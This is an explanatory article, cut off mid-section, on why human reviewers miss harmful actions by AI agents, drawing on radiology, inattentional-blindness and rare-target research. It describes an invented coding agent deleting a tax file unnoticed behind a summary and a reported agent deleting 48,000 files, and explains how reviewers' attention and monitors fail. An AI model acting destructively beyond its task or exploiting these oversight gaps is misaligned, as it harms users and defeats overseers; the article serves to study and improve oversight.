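# How the limits of human attention affect oversight of AI systems

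## From an AI system's action to a person's judgement

Human oversight of an AI system means people watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, and companies rely on it heavily for AI agents. These are programs built on language models that carry out a task over many steps, running commands and editing files without a person directing each step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems by Pan and colleagues, which found that 74% rely mainly on human evaluation. But people can evaluate only what they notice, and they notice a small part of what an agent does. Oversight is attention-gated when an action is evaluated only if a person attends to it.

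Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a function that misreads dates. The agent fixes it in forty steps, but at step 23 it deletes a file of regional tax settings that it mistakes for leftover test data. No test covers that file, so every test passes. The agent closes with a two-line summary, correctly reporting that the function works and the tests pass. The deletion command appears in the trajectory, the full record of the run's messages, reasoning, tool calls and results, but the programmer reads only the summary before accepting the work.

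The example is hypothetical, but agents do delete things they should not. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on a coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. That agent apologised for the damage, but the programmer in the example gets no such prompt to look for the missing tax settings.

### The chain of stages

Six things have to happen for a person to catch the deletion and respond to it. Software must record it. A person or a rule must select that record for review. Often the selection is made by a monitor, an automated system (usually another AI model) that reads trajectories and flags suspicious ones. The review screen must show the action itself, not just a summary that omits it. The reviewer must then look at it, recognise it as a problem, and act, for instance by restoring the file or stopping the agent. In the example, the review screen didn't show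 the deletion, so the programmer's skill at reading code couldn't help.

Inspectors divided up their work in this way long before AI agents existed. Sinclair's scheme for factory inspection, described in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Smart Quality Inspection for Manufacturing*, has four steps: present the product, search it for flaws, decide whether they matter, and accept or reject it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) ask whether the relevant information is available to overseers, whether they detect it and interpret it correctly, whether they are able to intervene, and whether a workable intervention exists. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs causal power over the system, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. For example, a reviewer who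 spots the deletion won't prevent harm if they have no authority to reverse it, or if they leave it alone to avoid delaying a release.

The chance of catching a harmful action is the product of the chances at each stage, where the bar means "given that the previous stage succeeded":

P(catch) = P(record) × P(select | record) × P(display | select) × P(look | display) × P(recognise | look) × P(act | recognise)

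Plant-health assessors use the same arithmetic. To estimate how much infested fruit the staff of a packing house will find, *Commodity risk assessment of Citrus L. fruits from South Africa* multiplies the share of fruit that is infested, the share of infested fruit that has visible signs, and the share of visibly infested fruit that staff notice under working conditions.

The table follows 1,000 harmful deletions through the chain. All the chances in it are invented.

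| Stage | Invented chance of passing | Deletions remaining, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Record | 95% | 950 |
| Select | 20% | 190 |
| Display | 90% | 171 |
| Look | 70% | 120 |
| Recognise | 60% | 72 |
| Act | 90% | 65 |

Reviewers stop about 6.5% of the deletions, although five of the six stages succeed more than half the time. If those five worked perfectly, the catch rate would still be 20%, because it is the product of the six stages' rates and cannot exceed the lowest of them. If the other rates stayed the same, training that raised recognition from 60% to 90% would bring the catch rate to 9.7%, and doubling the share of records that reach a reviewer would bring it to 12.9%.

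They may not hold. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a guard program that refers five actions a day to its human reviewer with one that refers five hundred, and notes that every referral draws on the same limited attention. Selecting more actions can therefore mean examining each one less carefully. Measured rates can also mislead. If a monitor flags mostly blatant deletions, reviewers will recognise a large share of what reaches them, but that share will be a poor guide to how they would do on subtle ones. The formula also covers only detection by reviewers, and a customer who finds the wrong tax on an invoice may expose the missing file instead.

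In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured the later part of such a chain with 36 participants, who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, one that passed the supplied checks but broke a requirement. The code was open in an editor, so recording, selection and display could not fail. For 65 of the 71 silent defects, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test. In 40 cases they checked something relevant to the task's requirements, in 35 the check produced evidence that revealed the defect, in 30 they understood that evidence, and in 26 they fixed the code. They fixed two more defects by other means, for a total of 28, or 39%.

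The largest drop was between checking at all and checking something relevant. Many participants reran the example they had been given, or asked the agent to "check" its own work. They rarely suspected a problem, and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects left unresolved. The percentages are a poor guide to other settings, because the researchers planted the defects and success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Even so, reviewers' confidence was clearly no substitute for measuring whether the defects had been resolved.

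### Selective attention

Selective attention is the processing of some of what is in view at the expense of the rest. Woodman (2026), in *Visual attention*, calls the feeling of taking in a whole scene an illusion and reviews the experiments that contradict it. When people search a display for an object that combines two features, such as a bar that is both red and vertical, each additional object typically adds 10 to 50 milliseconds to the search. If people processed everything at once, extra objects would not slow the search.

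Part of the explanation lies in how single nerve cells respond. A cell in area V4 of a macaque's visual system may fire rapidly for a red vertical bar and slowly for a green horizontal one. When both bars are in the part of the scene the cell responds to, it fires at roughly the average of the two rates, so the rest of the brain cannot tell from its signal which features are present. Once the monkey attends to one of the bars, the cell responds much as if that bar were alone, because attention filters out the other bar and makes the signal clear.

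People can look directly at something without noticing it. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, note that most radiologists who failed to report a picture of a gorilla in a lung scan had looked at it. People are also poor at remembering where they looked. In an experiment by Võ and colleagues, described in the same review, participants viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. Their answers were no better than their guesses about where somebody else would have looked. A reviewer who sincerely reports having gone through a whole trajectory may be similarly mistaken, though the participants in that experiment were not reading text.

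Experts also learn where targets don't occur, and they skip those places. Rubin and colleagues found that radiologists searched on average only 26% of the lung tissue in a CT scan (a stack of X-ray slices through the body), yet the part they searched contained 75% of the nodules, the small growths they were looking for. Skipping the rest saves effort and works well as long as targets appear in their usual places.

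### Three kinds of failure

A reviewer with the whole trajectory on screen can still fail to catch the deletion in three ways. They may never look at the command. They may look at it but register only another housekeeping line. Or they may notice the deletion, assume the file was temporary, and raise no objection.

Radiology researchers divide missed abnormalities into search, recognition and decision errors. Kundel, Nodine and their colleagues told these apart by tracking clinicians' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for nodules. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives their rule. If the gaze never landed on a missed nodule, they counted the miss as a search error. If it came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule for less than 600 milliseconds, they counted a recognition error, and if it stayed longer, a decision error. About 30% of the misses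 were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors, so the clinician's gaze had reached the nodule in about 70% of misses.

The split between recognition and decision is the less reliable part of this result. It depends on a single time cut-off, and *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* objects that different abnormalities take different lengths of time to recognise. A long gaze at a nodule does not show that the clinician consciously considered and dismissed it. This may be why *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, which counts an error as cognitive only when the radiologist identified the abnormality and then misjudged it, classes 20–40% of errors as cognitive and 60–80% as failures to identify the abnormality.

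The proportions of search, recognition and decision errors also change with what is being viewed. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports relatively few decision errors in lung screening with CT. In a simulated flight through the colon, where the display moves the viewer past every surface, there were almost no search errors and most misses were recognition errors. There is therefore no reason to expect the chest X-ray figures to hold for trajectories.

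The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Highlighting the deletion command helps a reviewer who would otherwise not have looked at it, but does little for one who looked and thought the file disposable; that reviewer needs to know what the file was for. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) divides such misses more finely and also matches remedies to causes. Instructions or incentives can help observers who see the thing but demand too much evidence before reporting it, and rehearsal can help those who see it and then forget it. A limit of perception calls for changing the display or how people search it.

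### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory provides the terms used to measure how well people make such judgements. In its simplest form, the world is in one of two states and the person gives one of two responses.

| | Harmful deletion | No harmful deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reports a problem | Hit | False alarm |
| Reviewer reports nothing | Miss | Correct rejection |

*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains the reasoning behind the table. Each case gives the observer some amount of evidence that a target is present. Cases with a target give more on average, but the two groups overlap, so some harmless cases look worse than some harmful ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages. It measures how well the observer can tell targets from non-targets, regardless of how readily they say yes. The criterion is the amount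 of evidence the observer requires before reporting a target.

Two invented reviewers show why both the hit rate and the false alarm rate are necessary. Anna reports 84% of harmful deletions and raises a false alarm on 16% of harmless ones. Ben reports only 50% of harmful deletions, but his false alarm rate is just over 2%. The usual formula for sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Both reviewers have a sensitivity of about 2, so they can tell harmful deletions from harmless ones equally well. Ben reports fewer of the harmful ones because he wants more evidence before he reports a deletion, and the hit rate alone would make him look much worse than Anna.

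Teaching Ben to read code more closely would therefore not address his problem. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes how a criterion shifts with the payoffs for hits and false alarms. A reviewer whose colleagues resent every needless interruption has reason to set it high. The criterion also tends to rise when targets are rare. A hit rate without a false alarm rate does not show whether reviewers could not see the problem or were reluctant to call it a problem. The four outcomes also do not show where in the chain a miss arose. A deletion that never reached the screen counts as a miss, although nobody applied a criterion to it.

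### What radiology can and cannot show

Much of the best evidence on missed targets comes from radiology, where the observers are trained experts doing their own work. In screening, the targets are rare, as serious faults in an agent's work may be. A biopsy, a later scan or a second look at the original scan can also show whether a tumour was there. Many principles from simplified laboratory searches also appear to hold for medical images, according to *Inattentional blindness in medicine*.

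There is little comparable research on agents so far. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on overseeing AI is either controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument. It can also be unclear what the right answer is. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judgements can be counted as hits or misses only if there is a correct answer, and for some agent actions there is only a range of opinions.

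An X-ray is a fixed image that a radiologist can see all at once, whereas an AI agent's trajectory is a long text that a reviewer takes in piece by piece, partly through descriptions written by the agent itself. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but consequential errors when the display listed an agent's steps with summaries in between. CT scans are somewhat more like trajectories because radiologists scroll through stacks of images, but a nodule is still a visible object in one place.

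A fault in a trajectory may not be visible at any single step. The deletion at step 23 is harmless or disastrous depending on what the file was for. The reviewer may have to learn this from an instruction twenty steps earlier or from another part of the code. In one task set by Dissanayake and colleagues, the agent's billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error. A participant could find it by reading the code with refunds in mind, or by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance was not zero.

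Radiology is thus a better guide to whether reviewers look, and to how much evidence they demand, than to whether they will work out that something is wrong. Eye tracking, its main instrument, may not transfer either. The same researchers recorded their participants' eye movements and found no reliable difference in gaze between the defects people resolved and those they missed. The share of time participants spent not typing was more informative, at 62% on tasks where they resolved the defect and 43% on tasks where they did not.

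## Missing what one is not looking for

The programmer in the example wanted to know whether the agent had fixed the date function. Even with the whole trajectory on screen, they would probably have read it with dates in mind, and a command that deletes a tax file has nothing to do with dates. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while attending to another task. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, and their experiments show that a person's task strongly influences what they notice, and that people can miss even large, bizarre things.

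### From overlapping films to a gorilla

In 1975 Neisser and Becklen used a half-silvered mirror to superimpose two films, one of a hand-slapping game and the other of three people passing a basketball. Participants pressed a button for each slap or each pass, and they could easily follow one game while ignoring the other. The films also included odd events, such as the hand-slappers stopping to shake hands and, later, the ball vanishing while the players went on miming passes for 20 seconds. *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) reports that only one of the 24 participants mentioned the handshake unprompted, and nobody mentioned the missing ball. Half showed no sign of noticing any of the odd events.

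In a later version by Neisser and a colleague, a woman with an open umbrella walked through the basketball game for about four seconds. Only six of 28 people tracking one team's passes reported her, whereas people who watched without a task always did. Becklen and Cervone tested whether the others had seen her and forgotten. They stopped the film while she was still in the middle of the court and questioned people at once. Only 7% mentioned her, compared with about a third when she had time to leave the scene. If forgetting were the cause, stopping the film early should have produced more reports.

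The overlapping films looked ghostly, so viewers might have missed the woman because she was hard to see. Simons and Chabris therefore made some videos by overlapping films and others with a single camera, so that the actors looked solid. Their 192 observers counted passes by a team in white or a team in black. Partway through, a woman carrying an umbrella or wearing a gorilla suit crossed the scene for five seconds. Overall, 46% of observers missed her, and even in the single-camera videos a third did. In a further video the gorilla stopped, faced the camera and thumped its chest, and six of the 12 viewers did not notice it.

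When observers had to keep separate counts of bounced and aerial passes, the share who noticed the unexpected visitor fell from 64% to 45%. The same thing can happen to experts. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes an experiment in which surgeons and surgical trainees watched a video of an operation with a swab left near the edge of the picture. Sixteen of the 34 who only watched noticed the swab, compared with 3 of the 39 who also had to count the movements of two instruments.

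"Blindness" may be too strong a word, because some people who deny seeing something have still taken in a little of it. In the first experiment of *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, participants judged the arms of a cross shown for a fifth of a second, and on the last trial a red line appeared beside it. About 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual, but when asked to guess which side the line had been on, 64% of them chose correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance. In later experiments, the researchers measured false alarms by also questioning people who had been shown no extra line, and found that participants as a group were reluctant to say they had noticed something. A pointed question might help a reviewer report what they partly saw, but nobody will have a reason to ask it if the reviewer says nothing looked wrong.

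### What people are set to notice

Simons and Chabris also found that whether people noticed the gorilla depended on which team they watched. Of those counting the black team's passes, 58% noticed the gorilla, which was also black, compared with 27% of those counting the white team's. The woman with the umbrella wore pale colours that matched neither team, and the choice of team made little difference to how many people noticed her.

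A study by Most and colleagues tested this more precisely with black and white shapes that drifted around a computer screen. Participants counted how often the shapes of one colour bounced off the edges. When they tracked the black shapes, they were more likely to notice an unexpected dark grey shape than a light grey one, and when they tracked the white shapes, the pattern reversed. The grey shapes were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from what participants were prepared to pick out, which psychologists call their attentional set. About 30% of participants missed even a bright red cross in a display that was otherwise black and white.

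An attentional set can involve meaning as well as appearance. *Setting sights higher* (Most, 2013) showed that people can set their attention for a category of things, and that this changes which unexpected objects they notice. A reviewer who reads a trajectory for "anything to do with dates" has this kind of set. Attentional sets may work partly by suppressing what people are trying to ignore. Simons and Chabris point out that their observers may have noticed the black gorilla because it resembled the players they were following, or because it differed from the players they were ignoring. If the second explanation is right, a reviewer who has learned to skip routine file operations will be especially likely to skip a harmful one.

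Simply having longer to look helps little in these tasks. In experiments with about 1,500 people, Wood and Simons (2019), in *Now or never*, doubled and even tripled the time an unexpected object was visible, but this barely changed the share of people who noticed it. Those who did notice it did so soon after it appeared. Extra time may help more in reviewing trajectories, since a reader can go back over a text but not a moving display, but probably only if the reader uses it to look for something other than what they were first looking for.

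Warning people about one surprise does not prepare them for others. In Smithsonian Magazine's *But did you see the gorilla*, Simons describes his 2010 sequel to the famous gorilla video, which he made for viewers who already expected a gorilla. They watched for it so intently that they missed other unexpected events.

### A gorilla in a lung scan

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tested whether experts doing familiar work would miss a gorilla, as people counting basketball passes had. They asked 24 radiologists to search the chest CT scans of five patients for lung nodules, which show up as small white blobs. They inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 radiologists, or 83%, did not report it. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at the gorilla, so they did not miss it by failing to look in the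 right place.

The researchers gave the same task to 25 people without medical training, and all of them missed the gorilla. *When Experts Go Blind* (Hughes, 2013) reports that the radiologists found 55% of the nodules and the untrained group 12%, so training had clearly improved the search for nodules. It is uncertain whether training also helped people notice the gorilla, because only four people across both groups saw it.

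Other researchers have since hidden gorillas in chest X-rays. In an online survey of 699 anaesthetists and trainees, 34 (5%) reported a gorilla. But there are three reasons to be cautious about concluding from gorilla studies that radiologists miss things that matter.

The gorilla in Drew and colleagues' study of radiologists was harder to see than its size suggests. It faded in and out over five images in a stack of 239 and was fully visible in only one. It was also dark, while the radiologists were looking for something white, and the experiments on attentional set suggest that they would tend to filter out dark things. Fading alone probably doesn't explain why radiologists missed it. When 51 chiropractic students viewed X-rays containing a gorilla at three levels of visibility, only ten noticed it at the highest level. This is weak evidence about experts, however, because the participants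 were students and each saw all three versions.

A second reason is that a gorilla has no medical meaning. Radiologists have learned what disease looks like, and might well spot a tumour they weren't looking for. A third is that the task was artificially narrow. Hospital radiologists are expected to report any important abnormality, and Wu and Wolfe note that radiologists are trained to find these abnormalities and may have search strategies for doing so.

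### A tumour in place of the gorilla

*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) used real disease in place of the gorilla. Fifty radiologists, half of them still in training, searched six chest CT scans after a practice one and clicked on every lung nodule at least 3 mm across. The last scan came from a patient who also had swollen lymph nodes and a breast tumour 9.1 cm wide, which was visible in 17 of the scan's 66 images. Afterwards the researchers asked whether the scan had shown anything else of medical interest, then asked directly about breast cancer and swollen lymph nodes.

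Thirty-three of the 50 radiologists (66%) said there was no sign of breast cancer, and 15 (30%) said there was no sign of swollen lymph nodes. These figures may be slightly low, because the researchers counted any yes to the direct questions as noticing. A few radiologists who said yes about breast cancer had just denied seeing anything unusual or any other medical finding, so they may have been responding to the hint in the question.

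This refutes the objection that radiologists miss only meaningless things. It also largely answers the objection about fading, because the tumour was part of the original scan and the researchers had chosen it for being easy to see. But the tumour lay outside the chest wall, where nobody would look for a lung nodule. Radiologists who missed it looked at it for about half a second on average, compared with 2.3 seconds for those who reported it. Some of those who missed it may hardly have looked there, unlike the radiologists who stared at the gorilla. Fewer radiologists missed the swollen lymph nodes, which lay inside the chest wall.

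Experience made no detectable difference among the radiologists. Those who missed the tumour had been out of medical school for 12.1 years on average, and those who found it for 12.8. The two groups were also about equally good at finding nodules, and specialists in chest imaging did no better than the others. Evidence from other fields is mixed. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. This may be because experience teaches officers to expect guns, so the gun was less of an unexpected object for them. A meta-analysis of 74 samples found hardly any link between scores on standard tests of general mental ability and noticing unexpected objects, so an employer probably can't solve the problem by hiring reviewers who score well on such tests.

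### Changing the instruction

Williams and colleagues' second study does support the objection that the task was too narrow. They showed the critical scan and one normal scan to 30 other radiologists and asked which of several abnormalities were present. This time only one radiologist (3%) missed the breast tumour and three (10%) missed the swollen lymph nodes. Nobody reported either problem in the normal scan, so the radiologists were not simply reporting more abnormalities regardless of what the scan showed.

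The radiologists in the second study had a list as well as a broad instruction, and the list included "a breast mass" and "lymphadenopathy" (swollen lymph nodes). They also viewed two scans instead of seven, worked online, and did not have to click on every nodule. The result shows that radiologists could easily find the tumour when something directed them to it. It does not establish that a broad instruction prevents inattentional blindness, because we don't know how many would have found the tumour if told only to report anything abnormal.

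Some evidence suggests that a general instruction is much less effective than naming the target. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists who read the scans in the routine way missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion missed them in four or five patients each, on average. Every patient had a lesion, however, so the comparison does not show how many false alarms the specific instruction would cause.

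Telling radiologists the reason for a scan may affect what they miss less than telling them to mark only nodules. In another study, radiologists read abdominal scans after learning that the patients were either liver donors or kidney donors, and reported any region that concerned them. They searched the organ they had been told about more thoroughly, but did not find a significantly larger share of its abnormalities. This may be because their task was open-ended from the start, and because several scans contained abnormalities that could have made them more alert.

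### Specific and loosely defined targets

Radiologists call an abnormality that is not the reason for the scan an incidental finding. In one review, they appeared in about a quarter of diagnostic images. Wolfe, who worked on the study that put a gorilla in a scan, argues with Alaoui Soce and Schill in *How did I miss that?* (2017) that the gorilla is a poor model for incidental findings. Radiologists don't look for gorillas, and people notice the one in the basketball video if they are told to watch for it. But a radiologist checking for pneumonia may miss cancer despite knowing that it is possible and should be reported.

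To imitate this, the researchers had ordinary volunteers search displays of photographed objects for six targets at once. Three were specific objects they had memorised, such as a particular rabbit or spoon, and three were categories, such as furniture or plants. Each display contained at most one target, and half contained none. Participants missed 9% of the specific targets and 27% of the category targets, although they had shown beforehand that they knew all six.

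The likely explanation is that people stop searching too soon. Searchers learn from experience how long it usually takes to find a target, and give up once that time has passed. Specific targets are quick to find, so someone used to finding them may stop before reaching an item that takes longer to recognise as furniture. On displays with no target, participants did give up slightly sooner when their list included specific targets than when all six targets were categories.

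In a second experiment, Wolfe and colleagues varied how many of the targets were category targets.

| Share of targets defined by category | Specific targets missed | Category targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 9% | 23% |
| 80% | 17% | 14% |

The gap was widest when category targets were uncommon, as incidental findings usually are, and it disappeared when most targets were category targets. So a loose definition does not by itself make a target easy to miss.

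A third experiment allowed two targets in one display. When a display held one target of each type, participants found only the specific target 35% of the time and only the category target 2% of the time. Finding the specific target did not affect their chance of finding the category target. But when both were category targets, participants found both in 57% of displays, more than the 42% expected from their success with single category targets. Finding the first may have reminded them to look for the second. Wolfe and colleagues suggest showing radiologists examples of incidental findings at the start of a session, an idea they had not yet tested. Each experiment had only 12 participants, who were looking at isolated objects, so the pattern is more likely than the exact percentages to carry over to other kinds of search.

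### Unexpected sentences in written reports

These experiments all used pictures or films, while trajectories consist mostly of text. The nearest evidence comes from *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021), which gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports, with three minutes to read each, and asked them to describe any abnormalities and propose a next step. One report contained an inserted sentence that did not belong. Some physicians' copies had a line from the television series *Doctor Who* warning the reader not to blink, while others had a statement, in the middle of a description of the spine, that the patient's pupils reacted normally to light.

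Three quarters of the physicians who received the television quotation marked it or commented on it, but only 22% of those who received the sentence about pupils did. The sentence about pupils blended in because all the sentences around it were medical too. This doesn't contradict the finding that people notice things similar to what they are attending to, since the physicians weren't picking out medical sentences from among other kinds. A harmful command in a trajectory is likely to resemble the sentence about pupils more than the quotation, because it is one plausible command among hundreds.

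The 22% probably underestimates how many physicians noticed the sentence. Kates and colleagues did not ask about it directly, and a physician who was listing abnormalities had little reason to mention normal pupils. But of those who noticed one of the two sentences, only one said they would contact the radiology department about it. A misplaced sentence may mean that part of another patient's report is in the wrong file, so noticing it is of limited use if nobody asks how it got there.

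### What the reviewer is asked to find

None of these experiments involved reviewing AI agents, so applying their results to that work is an inference. If reviewers' attention works the same way, the instruction they receive largely determines which problems they can notice. A programmer who asks "Does the date function work?" could miss the deleted tax file just as a radiologist marking nodules could miss the tumour outside the chest wall, and greater skill at checking date functions would not help. The participants who reran the supplied example in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding tasks may have missed problems for a similar reason, because they were looking for code that ran when they needed code that met the requirements.

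Adding "and report anything else that looks harmful" to the instruction may help less than it seems to. The reviewer would then have one specific target and one loosely defined one, and Wolfe's volunteers missed many of the loosely defined targets when they searched for both kinds. An instruction that names the problem, such as "list every file the agent deleted and say why", should work better, judging by Williams and colleagues' second study, but somebody has to think of the problem in advance.

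Broader instructions also have drawbacks. Hughes argues that the radiologists' narrow focus is what makes them useful, and that doctors who spread their attention widely enough to see the gorilla might miss a few life-threatening nodules. The gorilla experiment didn't test this, but the argument is reasonable, because participants in Neisser and Becklen's experiment found it much harder to follow both games than one. A reviewer who looks for every possible kind of harm may be worse at checking whether the code is correct.

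Broad instructions can also produce more false alarms. In a study of brain scans from 5,800 people, researchers saw possible incidental findings in about 10% and followed up about 3%, and most of those turned out to have no direct medical consequences. Wolfe and colleagues point out that when real problems are rare, a small rise in the false alarm rate affects many more cases than an equal fall in the miss rate. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 trajectories contain a harmful action unrelated to the task. With a narrow instruction, reviewers catch three of the ten and raise false alarms on 1% of the rest, or about 10 trajectories. With a broad instruction, they catch seven but raise false alarms on 5% of the rest, or about 50. In this invented example, the broad instruction catches four more harmful actions and adds about 40 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the harmful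 actions do and how long a false alarm takes to clear up.

Reviewers could avoid dividing their attention by searching more than once, with a different question each time. Williams and colleagues recommend aids such as checklists that help clinicians concentrate on one task at a time. In the University of Utah's *Missing the radiological forest for the trees*, Williams also suggests looking at the scan generally before searching for specific abnormalities. But each extra pass takes time, and a radiologist may already have to view 10,000 to 15,000 images a day, according to Auffermann, one of Williams's co-authors.

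Another option is to have somebody else do the second search. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* recommends additional review by people with different expectations or goals, for whom the unexpected thing would be part of the task. By the same reasoning, two reviewers who both check whether the date function works are likely to miss the same deletion. An organisation with two reviewers would probably do better to have one check the function and the other check what the agent changed elsewhere. An AI monitor could do one of these searches, although AI models can make similar omissions.

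## Missing what is rare

Suppose an organisation has told its reviewers to check every file an agent deleted, and why. Almost all of those deletions will be harmless. A reviewer may read hundreds of trajectories before reaching a harmful deletion like the lost tax settings, and by then may be less likely to catch it. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets as prevalence, the share of cases that contain a target, falls. It affects even people who know what they are looking for and know that it can occur.

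### From half the displays to one in a hundred

The best-known demonstration is *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner. Volunteers searched cluttered displays of objects, somewhat like X-ray images of luggage, and could take as long as they wanted on each one. They missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when one display in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

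The volunteers also spent less time on each display as they gave one correct "no" after another. Wolfe and his co-authors proposed that the volunteers were giving up in less time than it usually takes to find a target.

Researchers have since found the effect in many other tasks. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in luggage, and cancers in breast X-rays. The effect also occurs in professionals, including radiologists and airport security officers, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. But experiments with very rare targets are laborious. Showing each person 20 targets at a prevalence of 1% takes 2,000 displays, and few controlled studies use a lower prevalence.

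### Fifty cancers in a hospital's normal work

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in radiologists' everyday work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with a visible cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, under fictitious names. About 0.3% of screenings normally reveal cancer, and the added cases raised this only to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists shared the work, and none reported recognising a planted case.

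Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours. Half the cases now contained cancer, and the radiologists missed 12% of the cancers. The group had missed 30% of the same cancers in normal work. Some were hard to see, but at least one reader in the later session found each of the 15 that had been missed in normal work, and all six readers found the same seven.

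The two conditions differed in more than how rare cancer was. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less careful, so it cannot easily explain why they found more cancers. But interruptions or time pressure in normal work might explain some of the gap. A cleaner comparison would be hard to arrange. Radiologists in a real clinic would notice at once if half their patients seemed to have cancer, and a laboratory study with cancer in only 1% of cases would require them to read thousands of normal ones.

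The false alarm rate was 20% in normal work and 27% in the session, a difference that could be chance. The sensitivity (d′) calculated from these rates was about 1.4 in normal work and 1.8 in the session. In normal work, the radiologists may have been worse at telling cancers from normal tissue as well as more reluctant to report them, but with only 50 cancers the difference in sensitivity could easily be chance too.

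An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. Its measure of accuracy combined performance across all possible criteria, so it could stay the same while the radiologists became more reluctant to report disease. When Gur and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a shift in criterion.

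### Items that almost never appear

Mitroff and Biggs's *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2013) overcame the shortage of trials by using data from millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for banned items in simulated X-rays of luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 banned items appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

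Detection rates closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. This pattern cannot hold at arbitrarily low frequencies, because a detection rate cannot fall below zero.

Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013) reports that about half of the bags players searched contained something to find. Players therefore often said "yes", but they still missed the particular items that seldom appeared. Similarly, Mitroff points out that about 1% of mammograms may contain cancer, while any one sign of cancer is ten times rarer. In the same way, a reviewer of AI agents who finds a minor bug in every second trajectory could be poor at noticing a deletion of live data that occurs once in two thousand.

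The game data are less conclusive about why players missed rare items. Mitroff and Biggs did not assign frequencies to items at random, and some rare items may have been harder to see. Players also had fewer chances to learn what a rare item looks like. That lack of practice would matter in real work too. Teaching people to recognise the item would address it, but would do little for someone who knows the item well and doubts that it is there.

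### A stricter criterion and a shorter search

The two main explanations for why people miss rare things are that they stop searching earlier and that they apply a stricter criterion for reporting a sighting. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* illustrates both. Someone asked to look for lions in a park would not look for long, and would hesitate to shout after glimpsing something light brown. On safari in Kenya, the same person might search all day and shout readily.

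Both changes produce misses, and one way to tell them apart is to make targets very common. If people rush whichever answer they give most often, common targets should produce fast, careless "yes" answers. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, put targets in 98% of simulated bags. False alarms rose, but people did not say "yes" any faster, and they became much slower to say "no".

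In a second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert raised and lowered prevalence smoothly over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time people took to say "no" both followed prevalence up and down, while sensitivity and the time they took to say "yes" stayed about the same. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence changes both the criterion people apply to each item they examine and the quitting threshold that determines how long they search before giving up.

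Eye tracking also suggests that people stop searching too soon. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites work by Peltier and Becker in which most errors occurred because observers answered "no" before they had inspected the target.

Other experiments remove the opportunity to quit early. In *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015), people saw items one after another at a fixed pace and answered only when the sequence ended. They still missed targets more often when the targets were rare, and in ordinary searches they missed some rare targets that they had looked at directly. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* extends this to displays that change continuously, where a search has no natural end. People still missed more of the rare targets, and the effect was about as large as in static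 displays. Quitting early is therefore one cause of the misses, but the effect can occur without it.

### The best criterion when targets are rare

When targets are rare, an observer who wants to make as few errors as possible should use a stricter criterion. To see why, let x be the evidence a case provides, on a scale where non-targets average −d′/2 and targets average +d′/2. Assume that both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An observer whose criterion is at the neutral point midway between the averages, x = 0, has equal rates of misses and false alarms.
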